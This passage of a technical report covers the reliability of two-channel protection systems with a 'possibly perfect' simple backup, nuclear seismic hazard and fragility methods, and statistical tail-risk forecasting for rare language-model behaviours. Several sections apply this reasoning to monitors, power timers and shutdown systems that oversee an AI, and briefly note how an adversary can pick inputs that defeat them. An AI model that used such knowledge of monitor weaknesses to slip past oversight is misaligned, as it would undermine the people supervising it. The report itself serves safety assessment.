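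This kind of confidence is mostly unattainable for the AI itself, for the same reason that fault avoidance is. Driverless cars illustrate the limits of testing without it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites conservative Bayesian studies that identify circumstances in which road testing cannot feasibly demonstrate the desired reliability. Such confidence is much more attainable for a small fallback controller, and assessors can then calculate the value of its simplicity.

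### Two channels that can both fail

Protection systems often have two *channels*, separate systems that can each bring the plant to a safe state. Experiments have shown that programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same demands, because some demands are harder for everyone. So if each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, we can't multiply the two rates and claim that both will fail together only once in a million.

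Suppose that 1 per cent of demands are hard, that each channel fails on a tenth of those, and that neither ever fails on the rest. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands overall. But on a hard demand both fail with probability $0.1 \times 0.1$, so the pair fails once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as multiplication suggests. In general,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\, p_B + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B),$$

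where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are here the two channels' failure probabilities. The last term, a covariance, measures how far the demands that are hard for one channel are also hard for the other. Assessors seldom know it, and it changes with the share of hard demands.

Littlewood and Povyakalo describe a real two-channel system that needed a failure probability of $10^{-6}$. Its engineers multiplied channel claims of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-2}$, arguing that these were pessimistic enough to make up for any tendency of the channels to fail together. Littlewood and Povyakalo were sceptical of using pessimism about one thing to offset optimism about another, and calculated what it would take to justify the claim. With channel claims of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$, an assessor who is 90 per cent sure that the channels fail together no more often than independent ones would need 43,667 failure-free demands on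 the whole system, while one who is 99 per cent sure would need only 1,055. An assessor who can justify greater confidence in the channels' diversity therefore needs far fewer tests.

### A backup that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a valid way to multiply probabilities in a two-channel system. They considered a complex channel A, which is certain to fail eventually, and a channel B so simple that it may have no design faults. They call B "possibly perfect". Perfect here means that the design will never cause a critical failure, however long it is in use, though B may still be slow or awkward to operate.

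Let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and from here on let $p_B$ be the probability that B is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. If A succeeds, A saves the plant, and if B is perfect, B does.
2. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail, so assume the worst, that it fails every time A does.
3. The probability that the pair fails is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. These two events are independent, so

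$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the limit is $10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-5}$, or one failure in 100,000 demands.

The third step differs from the mistake in the previous example, though it looks similar. There, both events concerned the same demand, so a hard demand made both more likely. Here, only A's failure depends on the demand. B was either perfect or imperfect when its developers finished it, and no demand can change that. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two urns. One holds every demand that could arise, with a black ball for each that A would get wrong. The other holds every program that B's developers might have produced, with a black ball for each imperfect one. Someone draws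 a ball from each urn. If they already know the share of black balls in each, seeing the colour of one ball doesn't help them predict the colour of the other.

The second urn is hypothetical, since the developers wrote only one program, but a well-known experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson came close to filling one with 27 versions of the same program. Six of them never failed in extensive testing, so a program from that urn has roughly a 22 per cent chance of being perfect, far below 99 per cent. Littlewood and Rushby believe that simple, formally verified channels can do much better, and consider values of $p_B$ between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$ credible. Because nobody had experience of estimating this quantity, as they admit, they used the cautious end of the range in their example.

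The same reasoning works for an AI that runs continuously and is checked by a simple monitor. If the AI does something unsafe once in 1,000 hours, and the probability that the monitor is imperfect is $10^{-3}$, the average rate of undetected unsafe acts is at most one in a million hours. An assessor must add to this the rate of failures in anything the AI and the monitor share, such as a sensor.

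### When one doubt feeds another

So far $p_A$ and $p_B$ have been known numbers. A real assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked even though the failures themselves are independent. Suppose A fails during a test. The assessor may start to doubt that A's developers understood the requirements, and if B's developers worked from the same requirements, the assessor will have less confidence in B too.

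The effect can be large. An assessor might be 90 per cent sure that everybody understood the requirements. If they did, $p_A$ is $10^{-4}$ and $p_B$ is $10^{-3}$, and if not, the values are $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-1}$. The averages are about $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$ for A and $1.1 \times 10^{-2}$ for B, and their product is about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$. The correct method is to multiply $p_A$ by $p_B$ within each case and then average, which gives about $10^{-4}$, roughly eight times as much.

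Littlewood and Rushby's remedy is to set aside a probability $C$ that some shared misunderstanding or shared part defeats both channels, and to assume that the system then certainly fails. The limit becomes

$$C + (1-C)\,P_A P_B,$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessor's average values when there is no such shared problem. For $C$ they borrow a figure of $10^{-5}$ from British nuclear guidance, which advises against claiming a lower probability for common-cause failures. With the earlier numbers, the total is about $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Improving both channels to $10^{-4}$ would reduce the product to $10^{-8}$ but leave the total at $10^{-5}$, because $C$ now makes up almost all of it.

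The choice of $C$ is itself a guess. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012) looked for limits that need only separate beliefs about each channel, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. One of their results amounts to multiplying the claimed bounds and adding the doubts. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident that $p_A$ is below $10^{-4}$, and 90 per cent confident that $p_B$ is below $10^{-4}$, can be 85 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below $10^{-8}$.

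The average probability of failure, however, has to include the remaining 15 per cent. If the assessor is 95 per cent confident that $p_A$ is below $10^{-5}$ and 95 per cent confident that $p_B$ is below $10^{-2}$, the limit on the average is about 0.05, or one failure in 20 demands. This is because the two 5 per cent doubts might coincide, and the assessor has not ruled out a system that fails every time when they do. If the assessor is also certain that $p_A$ is no worse than $10^{-3}$ and $p_B$ is no worse than $10^{-1}$, the limit falls to about 5 in a million. It is therefore better to establish firm outer limits, even loose ones, before trying to refine the best estimate.

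Zhao and colleagues tackled another difficulty. A long run of successes might mean that B is perfect, or only that it fails extremely rarely, and tests cannot tell these apart. In the worst case, even an infinite number of successful tests would not raise an assessor's confidence in perfection. They therefore call a channel *quasi-perfect* if its failure probability is below some tiny value $\varepsilon$, and show that

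$$P(\text{system fails}) \le \varepsilon(1-p_B) + p_A\, p_B,$$

with $p_B$ now the probability that B is not even quasi-perfect. A reactor that makes two demands a year for 50 years might use an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-4}$, which gives a 99 per cent chance of no failure in its lifetime. Tests do help with this weaker claim, although slowly. In one of their illustrations, with $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the limit on $p_B$ falls from 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent after 100,000 tests, and becomes negligible only after ten million.

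Claiming that a channel is quasi-perfect rather than perfect has a drawback when the mix of demands is unknown. A perfect channel never fails, whatever the mix, but a quasi-perfect one only has a low failure probability on average. That average can rise if difficult demands turn out to be more common than they were in the tests.

### Needless trips

Adding channel B makes a missed action less likely, but it also adds a second device that can shut the plant down for no reason. Littlewood and Rushby combine the two kinds of failure in one formula for the risk per year:

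$$\text{risk} \le c\, d\,(C + P_A P_B) + c_A F_A + c_B F_B P'_B.$$

Here $d$ is the number of demands a year and $c$ is the cost of missing one. $F_A$ is how often A trips needlessly. $F_B$ is how often B would trip needlessly if it had a fault that can cause this, and $P'_B$ is the probability that it has such a fault. A needless trip costs $c_A$ if A causes it and $c_B$ if B does.

Only the first term, for missed actions, contains the demand rate. A backup can miss an action only when a demand arises, which is rare, but it can trip needlessly at any other time. Suppose there is one demand a year and the pair misses one in 50,000. If a faulty B would trip needlessly once in ten years, and the probability of such a fault is 1 per cent, B adds one needless trip in 1,000 years on average, which is 50 times the rate of missed actions. These extra trips hardly matter for a reactor that can restart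 the next day, but they matter a great deal if stopping is dangerous.

Efforts to prevent false alarms can cause real ones to be missed. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfers could no longer send commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to prevent false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

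### Assuming that the AI always fails

Estimating $p_A$ requires the operational profile, which is unknown for extreme events. For the hypothetical shutdown system at the start, the share of extreme events can change the result several hundredfold.

The two-channel limit offers a way out. Since $p_A$ can never exceed 1, an assessor can simply set it to 1 and assume that A fails on every demand. Then

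$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_B,$$

and the shares $w_i$ of the different kinds of demand have disappeared from the calculation. If the probability that B is imperfect is one in 100, then the probability of failure on a random demand is at most one in 100, whether extreme events are rare or common and whatever the AI does. This is much weaker than $10^{-5}$, but it holds for any mix of demands, which no number of tests could achieve.

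The figure also means something different from an ordinary failure rate, such as that of a switch that fails on one demand in 100. A possibly perfect switch has a 99 per cent chance of always working and a 1 per cent chance of having a fault, which in the worst case makes it fail every time. If a company installs the same design in 1,000 data centres, it should therefore expect either no faulty switches or, with a probability of up to 1 per cent, the same fault in all of them, rather than ten faulty switches.

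The limit covers design faults only. Littlewood and Rushby leave out worn or broken hardware, which assessors must add separately. It also covers only the demands in B's specification, the written description of what B must handle. If a share $u$ of demands falls outside it, the limit rises to

$$u + (1-u)\,p_B.$$

With $p_B$ at 1 per cent and one demand in 50 outside the specification, the system may fail on about 3 per cent of demands. A braking controller that is perfect for dry roads does not reduce $u$ on an icy one. An assessor could instead define perfection as success on every demand that could arise, but then $p_B$ has to include the chance that the specification left something out. Under either definition, the assessor still needs to know how much of the unknown hazard distribution lies beyond what B was built for.

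An American Airlines flight in May 1997 shows how a backup can meet its specification and still do harm. The Airbus A300 had stalled and was rolling violently. Because its monitors treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as impossible, they took the roll as a sign that the system carrying the flight data had failed. They triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while the pilots were trying to recover the aircraft. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitors did not malfunction. The designers had chosen a poor sign of data system failure, and it was most misleading in an extreme event.

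For this reason they refuse to call the link between a measurement and the danger it stands for "perfect". The link is better in some situations than in others, so it has a reliability, which again depends on the mix of demands. A timer that cuts an AI's power after an hour unless a person renews its permission can be possibly perfect, because its specification involves only the clock and the renewal. A monitor that must recognise a pedestrian or a harmful plan cannot be, because its recognition has a failure rate that someone must measure.

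## How do engineers choose the extreme event to design for?

A backup can be perfect only for the demands in its specification, so someone has to decide how severe those demands may be. The nuclear industry has a well-developed method for deciding this for earthquakes. A reactor must shut down safely and stay cool afterwards in an earthquake rarer than any in the local record. The shaking that makes the shutdown necessary also threatens the equipment that carries it out, in every room at once.

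Nuclear engineers call an event that a plant must be designed to withstand a *design-basis event*. For earthquakes, the design hazard is the *safe shutdown earthquake*, the ground motion in which the equipment needed for safety must keep working. Anything more severe is a *beyond-design-basis event*, which the plant may well survive even though it wasn't specifically designed to. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed adding "design-basis event" and "beyond-design-basis event" to the general definitions in its reactor regulations. A draft guide issued with the proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would set thresholds for sorting events into the two groups.

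### From the largest credible earthquake to a hazard curve

For the reactors now running in the United States, engineers estimated the "maximum credible earthquake" at each site and applied a standard pattern of shaking. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Selection of a Seismic Scenario for an EPZ Boundary Determination* (2026), a US industry white paper, explains that this pattern ignored regional differences. The resulting design earthquakes also vary widely in how often they occur, so two plants could follow the same rule and end up with quite different risks. This is easy to miss because "credible" doesn't specify a frequency, and one geologist might use it for an earthquake that occurs once in 10,000 years while another uses it for one that occurs once in a million.

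The newer method, *probabilistic seismic hazard analysis*, considers all the earthquakes that could matter instead of looking for the largest. Analysts list every source that could shake the site, such as a fault or a region with scattered small earthquakes. For each source they estimate how often it produces earthquakes of each magnitude, and the largest it can produce. They then use equations for how shaking weakens with distance to work out what would reach the site. A common measure of the result is the peak acceleration of the ground, as a fraction of $g$, the acceleration of a falling object. Adding up the sources gives

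$$H(a) = \sum_i \nu_i \, P_i(a),$$

where $\nu_i$ is the number of earthquakes a year from source $i$, and $P_i(a)$ is the chance that one of them shakes the site harder than $a$. The total $H(a)$ is the *annual exceedance frequency*, and a plot of it against $a$ is the *hazard curve*.

Suppose a nearby fault ruptures once in 500 years, and 2 per cent of its earthquakes shake the site harder than 0.2 g. A busier fault farther away ruptures once in 50 years, but only 0.3 per cent of its earthquakes shake the site that hard. The first contributes $4 \times 10^{-5}$ a year and the second $6 \times 10^{-5}$, so shaking at the site exceeds 0.2 g about once in 10,000 years. Nobody has observed the site for that long, so engineers calculate the figure by multiplying each fault's rupture rate, which can be roughly estimated from history and geology, by a probability from a model of how shaking travels,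 then adding the results.

Both factors are uncertain. The NRC's *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion* (Regulatory Guide 1.208, 2007) states that earthquakes in the central and eastern United States have no clear connection with known faults. Catalogues of past earthquakes there are short and incomplete. Large earthquakes also don't always occur at the steady average rate that analysts often assume. On the Wasatch fault in Utah, several came hundreds to thousands of years apart, after quiet periods lasting thousands to tens of thousands of years. The guide therefore calls for applicants to survey the geology within 320 km of the site, in more detail at closer distances. Even so, workers excavating for earlier plants often found unknown faults.

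The end of the curve is also hard to set. Two earthquakes of the same magnitude and at the same distance can shake a site very differently. The guide cites a study by the power industry and the US Department of Energy that found no technical basis for ignoring values far above the average, except those beyond the limit set by the strength of the rock.

### Rival models and the experts who weigh them

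Specialists disagree about many of these inputs, so analysts arrange the competing models in a *logic tree*. Each path through the tree is one combination of models, with its own hazard curve and a weight that reflects the experts' confidence in it. Suppose a model with a weight of 0.8 implies that shaking exceeds 0.3 g with a frequency of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ a year, and another with a weight of 0.2 implies ten times that frequency. The weighted mean is $5.6 \times 10^{-5}$ a year. About 70 per cent of that comes from the second model, despite its low weight, so a mean hazard curve is fairly cautious as long as the tree includes the pessimistic view.

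US plants assign the weights through a procedure that the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) published in 1997. It has four levels of effort. At the more demanding levels, specialists present data and defend their preferred models at workshops, a smaller team builds the tree and sets the weights, and independent reviewers follow the work throughout. The team has to represent every technically defensible interpretation, including those its own members find unlikely. *Seismic Hazard Evaluations for U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Munson, Ake and colleagues, 2021) reports that operators relied on Level 3 studies when they recalculated their hazards after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Analysts report the mean curve together with percentiles to show how far the experts disagree. For instance, 84 per cent of the total weight lies at or below the 84th-percentile curve.

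The procedure makes judgement orderly and open to inspection, but no one can test whether 0.2 was the right weight for the rival model. A tree also can't include a fault that nobody has proposed. In July 2026 NRC staff noted that the US Geological Survey's national hazard model may omit some faults that contribute significantly to the hazard in the western states, and asked applicants who rely on the model to justify doing so.

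Regulators have also used expert judgement to set other kinds of design hazard. To choose the size of pipe break that reactors must withstand, NRC staff asked experts to estimate the size of break expected once in 100,000 years. The staff then adjusted the estimate for causes the experts had not explicitly addressed, including earthquakes.

### The US rule for the design earthquake

Regulatory Guide 1.208 turns the hazard curve into a design motion using two points on the mean curve. These are the ground motions that the site exceeds with a frequency of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$ a year, or once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 years. Call them $a_4$ and $a_5$. Their ratio, $A_R = a_5 / a_4$, measures how much stronger earthquakes become as they become ten times rarer. The design motion is

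$$a_4 \times \max\{1.0,\; 0.6\,A_R^{0.8}\}.$$

If $a_4$ is 0.20 g and $a_5$ is 0.50 g, then $A_R$ is 2.5 and the multiplier is $0.6 \times 2.5^{0.8}$, or about 1.25. The plant must therefore withstand 0.25 g. A second site with the same $a_4$ but an $a_5$ of 0.80 g has a multiplier of 1.82 and a design motion of 0.36 g, because its rarer earthquakes produce much stronger shaking. When $A_R$ is below about 1.9, the multiplier stays at 1. Above 4.2, the formula's assumptions no longer hold, and under the guide engineers may use 45 per cent of $a_5$ instead. The two rules give almost the same result at 4.2.

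Engineers repeat the calculation for different vibration frequencies, because a large building responds to slow swaying and a small device in a cabinet responds to rapid shaking. This produces a curve called the *ground motion response spectrum*, which this report calls the site design spectrum. Its peak ground acceleration is a convenient label for the whole curve. The guide describes one acceptable method, and applicants may propose others.

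The formula targets a frequency of $10^{-5}$ a year for the onset of significant permanent deformation, which is less severe than outright failure. It assumes that the NRC's other design requirements keep the chance of unacceptable performance below about 1 per cent at the design motion and below about 10 per cent at 1.5 times that motion.

Whether $10^{-5}$ a year is rare enough depends on how much harm a failure would do, so studying earthquakes alone cannot settle it. Engineering standards therefore set stricter targets for more dangerous facilities. If an accident without any protective measures could expose people to a radiation dose of more than 100 rem, the target is $10^{-5}$ a year. For 25 to 100 rem it is $4 \times 10^{-5}$, and for the least dangerous facilities it is $2 \times 10^{-4}$. The Nuclear Energy Institute separately proposed reserving the strictest category for doses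 above 500 rem. The NRC staff replied that the institute had given no technical basis for its dose limits.

### How much shaking can the equipment take?

A component's fragility, plotted against the strength of shaking, is its *fragility curve*. Engineers usually assume that it has the form

$$F(a) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(a/C_{50})}{\beta}\right),$$

where $C_{50}$ is the shaking at which failure is as likely as not, $\beta$ measures how gradually the curve rises, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. According to EPRI's *Seismic Evaluation Guidance* (2012), from the US power industry's research institute, $\beta$ typically lies between 0.3 and 0.6. It combines random variation with the engineers' own lack of knowledge.

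EPRI's researchers shook relays, the electrical switches that pass signals around a plant, to find out when their contacts would "chatter", or open and close for an instant. None chattered while energised. When de-energised, some models did not chatter even at the highest levels tested, but others did under rapid vibration. The researchers concluded that this sensitivity generally depends on the particular device and is best found by testing each one. Engineers also walk through the plant to check that the equipment is still in the condition the analysis assumes.

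For many decisions a single point on the curve is enough. The *high-confidence capacity* is the shaking at which engineers are 95 per cent confident that the chance of failure is below 5 per cent. The industry's name for it is HCLPF, for "high confidence of low probability of failure". On a curve that combines both kinds of uncertainty, it falls where the chance of failure is about 1 per cent, so

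$$C_{1} = C_{50}\, e^{-2.326\,\beta}.$$

A component that just meets the guide's first condition at the example site has a $C_1$ of 0.25 g. If $\beta$ is 0.4, its $C_{50}$ is 0.63 g. Its chance of failure at 1.5 times the design motion is then about 9 per cent, so it also just meets the second condition.

### Combining the two curves

To find how often the component will fail, engineers use the sum $\sum w_i f_i$ again, with the hazard curve supplying the weights that are missing for most other hazards. EPRI gives a shortcut for hazard curves that are roughly straight when both axes are logarithmic. With $K = 1/\log_{10} A_R$, the annual frequency of failure is

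$$P_F = H(C_1)\, \exp\!\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(K\beta)^2 - 2.326\,K\beta\right].$$

At the example site $K$ is 2.51, so $K\beta$ is almost exactly 1 and the exponential is 0.16. Shaking exceeds 0.25 g $5.7 \times 10^{-5}$ times a year. The component therefore fails about $9 \times 10^{-6}$ times a year, or once in 110,000 years, close to the guide's target. The table shows which earthquakes cause these failures.

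| Peak acceleration | Site exceeds it once in | Component's chance of failure | Share of failures from stronger earthquakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 g | 10,000 years | 0.2% | 99% |
| 0.25 g (design) | 17,000 years | 1% | 97% |
| 0.375 g | 49,000 years | 9% | 83% |
| 0.50 g | 100,000 years | 28% | 64% |
| 0.75 g | 280,000 years | 66% | 34% |
| 1.00 g | 570,000 years | 87% | 18% |

Almost all the failures come from earthquakes beyond the design basis, and nearly two-thirds come from those that happen less than once in 100,000 years. Treating the hazard curve as a straight line exaggerates these shares somewhat, because real hazard curves bend downwards. EPRI finds that this simplification overstates the frequency of failure by about 10 to 20 per cent.

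The estimated failure rate depends much less on the fragility curve than on the hazard curve. With the same high-confidence capacity, the component would fail about 1.4 times as often if $\beta$ were 0.3 instead of 0.4, and about 0.6 times as often if $\beta$ were 0.6. But if every earthquake were ten times as common as the experts believe, the component would fail ten times as often. EPRI warns of an exception at sites where $A_R$ is below about 1.75, mostly in the west. There the result depends heavily on the lower end of the fragility curve, and many experienced engineers doubt that the formula still applies at that end.

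### A proposal that avoids the tail

The far end of the hazard curve therefore matters most, and experts know least about it. The Nuclear Energy Institute's white paper is an industry proposal for choosing an earthquake beyond the design basis without over-relying on these "highly uncertain tails". Applicants would use this earthquake to help set the *emergency planning zone* (EPZ), the area in which officials prepare measures such as evacuation, rather than to design the plant. Applicants for small and other new reactors may set their own EPZ instead of using the 10-mile zone around large US plants. To set the boundary, they have to calculate the radiation released in severe accidents, including one caused by such an earthquake.

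Its basic rule is to use twice the site design spectrum, up to a limit of 1.0 g. That limit applies only if ground motion of 1.0 g is rarer than $3 \times 10^{-5}$ a year, or about once in 33,000 years. Where it is more common, the limit rises to the ground motion that has that frequency.

The factor of two comes from existing plants. After Fukushima, the NRC required detailed seismic assessments from plants where the new site design spectrum was higher than the earthquake they were built for. The institute looked at 17 reactor units, leaving out one on unusually soft ground. The shaking at which a plant has a 1 per cent chance of core damage ranged up to about twice the new site spectrum. The institute expects new reactors to do better, and argues that the factor rewards designers who strengthen their plants, because a stronger plant needs a smaller zone. A multiple is also easy to apply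 early, before a full risk assessment for the site. The white paper acknowledges that the number came from professional judgement rather than a formula.

The institute bases the upper limit on the damage an earthquake would do to other infrastructure. Regional power supplies have a 51 per cent chance of failing at 0.3 g and a 99 per cent chance at 1.0 g, mainly because ceramic insulators on large transformers break. Roads, bridges and communications towers may also be unusable. Officials would then have to improvise, so the institute sees little value in planning for stronger earthquakes. That is reasonable for an evacuation plan, but it would be a poor reason to limit the design hazard of a shutdown system, which is needed even more when nobody can evacuate.

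Once the earthquake is chosen, the method replaces each fragility curve with a pass or fail. It assumes that any component with more than a 10 per cent chance of failure will fail, in whatever way releases the most radiation, and that everything else will work. It gives no credit for operator actions in the first 24 hours unless an analysis shows that the operators' chance of error is below 10 per cent.

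The white paper applies this to a real small-reactor design, with the component names removed. The site's design motion is 0.25 g, so the chosen earthquake is 0.50 g. Of 50 groups of components, 36 fail. The plant loses all electrical power, normal cooling and every building except the reactor building, and its ability to control the nuclear reaction is degraded. The average calculated dose over the first 96 hours is 9 rem at 25 metres and 0.7 rem at 100 metres. Since the NRC's criterion is 1 rem, the earthquake requires a zone of less than 100 metres, or less than 200 metres using a more cautious dose estimate. Other hazards could require a larger zone.

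The last step is to check for a cliff edge. Analysts find how often the chosen earthquake occurs on the mean hazard curve, then read off the stronger motion that has the same frequency on the 84th-percentile curve. If the difference is less than 10 per cent, they add 10 per cent instead. They then add every component that would fail the test at this higher level to the list of failures and recalculate the dose. In the example, raising the motion from 0.50 g to 0.70 g adds one group, which reaches a 10 per cent chance of failure at 0.60 g. The white paper does not give the new dose, but argues that cliff edges are unusual in earthquakes because damage tends to grow smoothly, whereas a flood causes no damage until it rises over a barrier. The check can find a cliff edge only within the range it covers, which in the example excludes the next weakest group, at 0.90 g.

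### How well does the proposal hold up?

The institute calculated how often its chosen earthquake would occur at 11 existing sites, to show that it is rare enough. Shaking at twice the site design spectrum, or at 1.0 g at the one site where that limit applied, occurs between once in 35,000 and once in 110,000 years. These earthquakes are rarer than the core-melt accident that NRC guidance refers to, which has a frequency of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ a year, or once in 20,000 years. The institute then divided the earthquake frequencies by ten, reasoning that the assumed damage would follow such an earthquake at most 10 per cent of the time.

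The worked example does not support that last inference. The institute expects at least one of the necessary failures to have a probability close to 10 per cent. But the strongest group on the list of failures already has a 10 per cent chance of failing at 0.30 g. With a $\beta$ of 0.4, it has about an even chance of failing at 0.50 g, and the weaker groups are even more likely to fail. Since one earthquake shakes all the groups, they could easily fail together, so an earthquake of 0.50 g might cause the damage as much as half the time.

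The conclusion mostly holds without the factor of ten, because the mean frequencies are below the benchmark at every site. It is less secure once uncertainty about the hazard is included. Six sites have 95th-percentile estimates, and at two of them the estimated frequency of the earthquake itself is above the benchmark, at $7.4 \times 10^{-5}$ and $8.7 \times 10^{-5}$ a year. Halving these figures would bring both below the benchmark, though the second only narrowly.

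The regulator's staff responded cautiously to an earlier version in the NRC's *Preliminary Observations, Comments, and Questions on NEI White Paper* (2024). They questioned why sites with strong earthquakes should have a limit of 1.0 g, and objected that peak acceleration alone is a poor guide to damage. They also doubted that a component should count as fully successful just because it passes the 10 per cent test, especially in new designs that mix nuclear and ordinary building standards. Since many new designs may have no containment building, they asked why the institute had looked at core damage rather than large early releases of radiation.

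A marked-up comparison from the Nuclear Energy Institute shows that the 2026 version added the worked example and the frequency condition on the 1.0 g limit. In the accompanying letter, *Request for NRC Review and Endorsement of NEI White Paper*, Facemire (2026) says the new version addresses the staff's comments. The NRC does not appear to have published a decision since.

### What the method needs

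Engineers can combine a hazard curve with a fragility curve only because both use the same measure of severity. Finding a good measure took research even for earthquakes. Regulatory Guide 1.208 describes a comparison of several measures, including peak acceleration, in which *cumulative absolute velocity*, which builds up over the whole period of shaking, predicted damage best. AI failures have no agreed measure of severity, so engineers cannot yet draw either curve for them.

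The method also needs physical models to extend the curve beyond observed events. Geologists can estimate the largest earthquake a fault can produce from the length or area that might rupture, even if the fault has never ruptured in recorded history. They can also use evidence from similar regions, because the same physics applies to rock everywhere. A technical report for the NRC requires design motions to agree with both recordings of strong shaking and seismological theory, so engineers can use each to find errors in the other.

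Finally, the method needs a long record. Written catalogues are too short for earthquakes that occur once in 10,000 years, but large earthquakes can leave traces in the ground, and the guide directs applicants to geological evidence from the last 1.8 million years. That evidence is useful because the processes that cause earthquakes change very slowly and are not affected by what people build. A hazard that changes within a few years, or that adapts to the safety system meant to contain it, leaves no comparable record.

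## What can be guaranteed when the hazard distribution is unknown?

Drawing a hazard curve for an AI system first requires a scale of severity. Seismologists use ground motion, which instruments record whether or not anything breaks. The scales used for AI instead grade the resulting harm. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores incidents from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic") on ten types of harm, including physical injury and financial loss. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) points out that these labels rank incidents but do not justify treating the steps between them as equal. On a similar scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a single level covers both financial losses from $100 million to $10 billion and the loss of up to a million lives.

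A harm score also mixes the hazard with the response to it. If a shutdown system stops a dangerous episode early, the incident gets a low score or none, so the record understates how severe the hazard was. Earthquake engineers avoid this by keeping the hazard curve separate from the fragility curve.

The historical record of AI incidents is short, and archives define incidents differently. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the AI Incident Database includes alleged harm and near misses, while another archive, AIAAIC, defines an incident as an event that becomes public. Under any definition, there are few examples of the most severe events. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) finds that historical data is lacking and that testing in near-real conditions is intractable. Nuclear engineers can partly make up for a lack of accident data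 by listing the ways a plant could fail, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes this method as poorly suited to language models, which work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

AI systems and their uses also change much faster than rock. Rueß and Burton (2022) note in *Safe AI* that the conditions a system works in can shift over time and produce situations nobody considered during design. For example, an AI that answers customers' questions one year may be managing their accounts the next.

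Finally, an opponent may choose the hazard to exploit a system's weak points, whereas natural hazards such as earthquakes occur regardless of them. If one input in a billion defeats a safety system and an attacker finds it, the attacker can send that input every time, raising the chance of failure on those demands from one in a billion to certainty. This risk can't be estimated from a record of accidental failures.

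Engineers can still make guarantees in several ways, each of which replaces the unknown hazard distribution with an assumption. Some of these assumptions are much easier to check than others.

### Surviving every event in a chosen set

The proofs for fallback controllers show that a system survives every event in a chosen set $W$. Whatever the distribution, it follows that

$$P(\text{failure}) \le P(\text{event outside } W).$$

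Such a proof guarantees nothing outside the set, and engineers cannot use it to calculate the probability on the right.

Researchers often choose sets of disturbances that are mathematically convenient. *Science of Safe AI* observes that work on attacks against computer vision often allows only limited changes to an image's pixels, whereas the disturbances that matter in practice are rain, fog and changes to the scene. Fog can change nearly every pixel by more than this limit, so a proof of robustness within the limit would not apply to such images.

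The system may also leave the set without anyone noticing. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a European car's sign detector that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. They warn that such situations, where safety claims no longer hold, are not simple to recognise in a complex environment.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases so far

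Extreme-value theory estimates how severe unseen events could be from the most severe ones on record. Engineers pick a high threshold $u$ and study only the events that cross it. For a wide range of distributions, the amount $y$ by which events exceed a high enough threshold approximately follows a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

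Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$, the shape, sets how slowly the tail thins out. When $\xi$ is 0, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. The excess that only one crossing in $N$ goes beyond is

$$y_N = \sigma\,\frac{N^{\xi} - 1}{\xi}, \quad \text{or } \sigma \ln N \text{ when } \xi = 0.$$

With a scale of 1 and $N$ of 10,000, the design level is about 9 if the shape is 0, about 27 if the shape is 0.2, and about 4 if the shape is −0.2, in which case no event can exceed 5. These shapes are hard to tell apart. With 100 recorded crossings and a true shape of 0, the usual 95 per cent interval for the shape runs from about −0.2 to 0.2, so the data are consistent with design levels of both 4 and 27. Narrowing the interval to ±0.02 takes about 10,000 crossings, and by then engineers would expect to have seen the event itself. The method also assumes that one unchanging process produces all the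 events.

Rare risky queries matter for language models because the models are used so often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates the probability that at least one of $n$ queries exceeds a given risk limit. If a share $s$ of queries exceeds the limit, that probability is $1-(1-s)^n$. If one query in a million does, the probability reaches 63 per cent after a million queries.

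In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, including researchers at the AI company Anthropic, use a small test to forecast how likely the worst query in a large deployment is to produce an unwanted behaviour. The test does not have to produce a failure. They estimate the probability $p$ that each test query produces the behaviour, convert it to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$ and take the ten highest scores. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries above each score and extend it to higher scores. Using a straight line amounts to assuming a shape parameter of 0.

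When the method predicted the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86 per cent of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of test sizes, it underestimated the risk about a third of the time. The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and the misuse experiments assume that attackers do not adapt.

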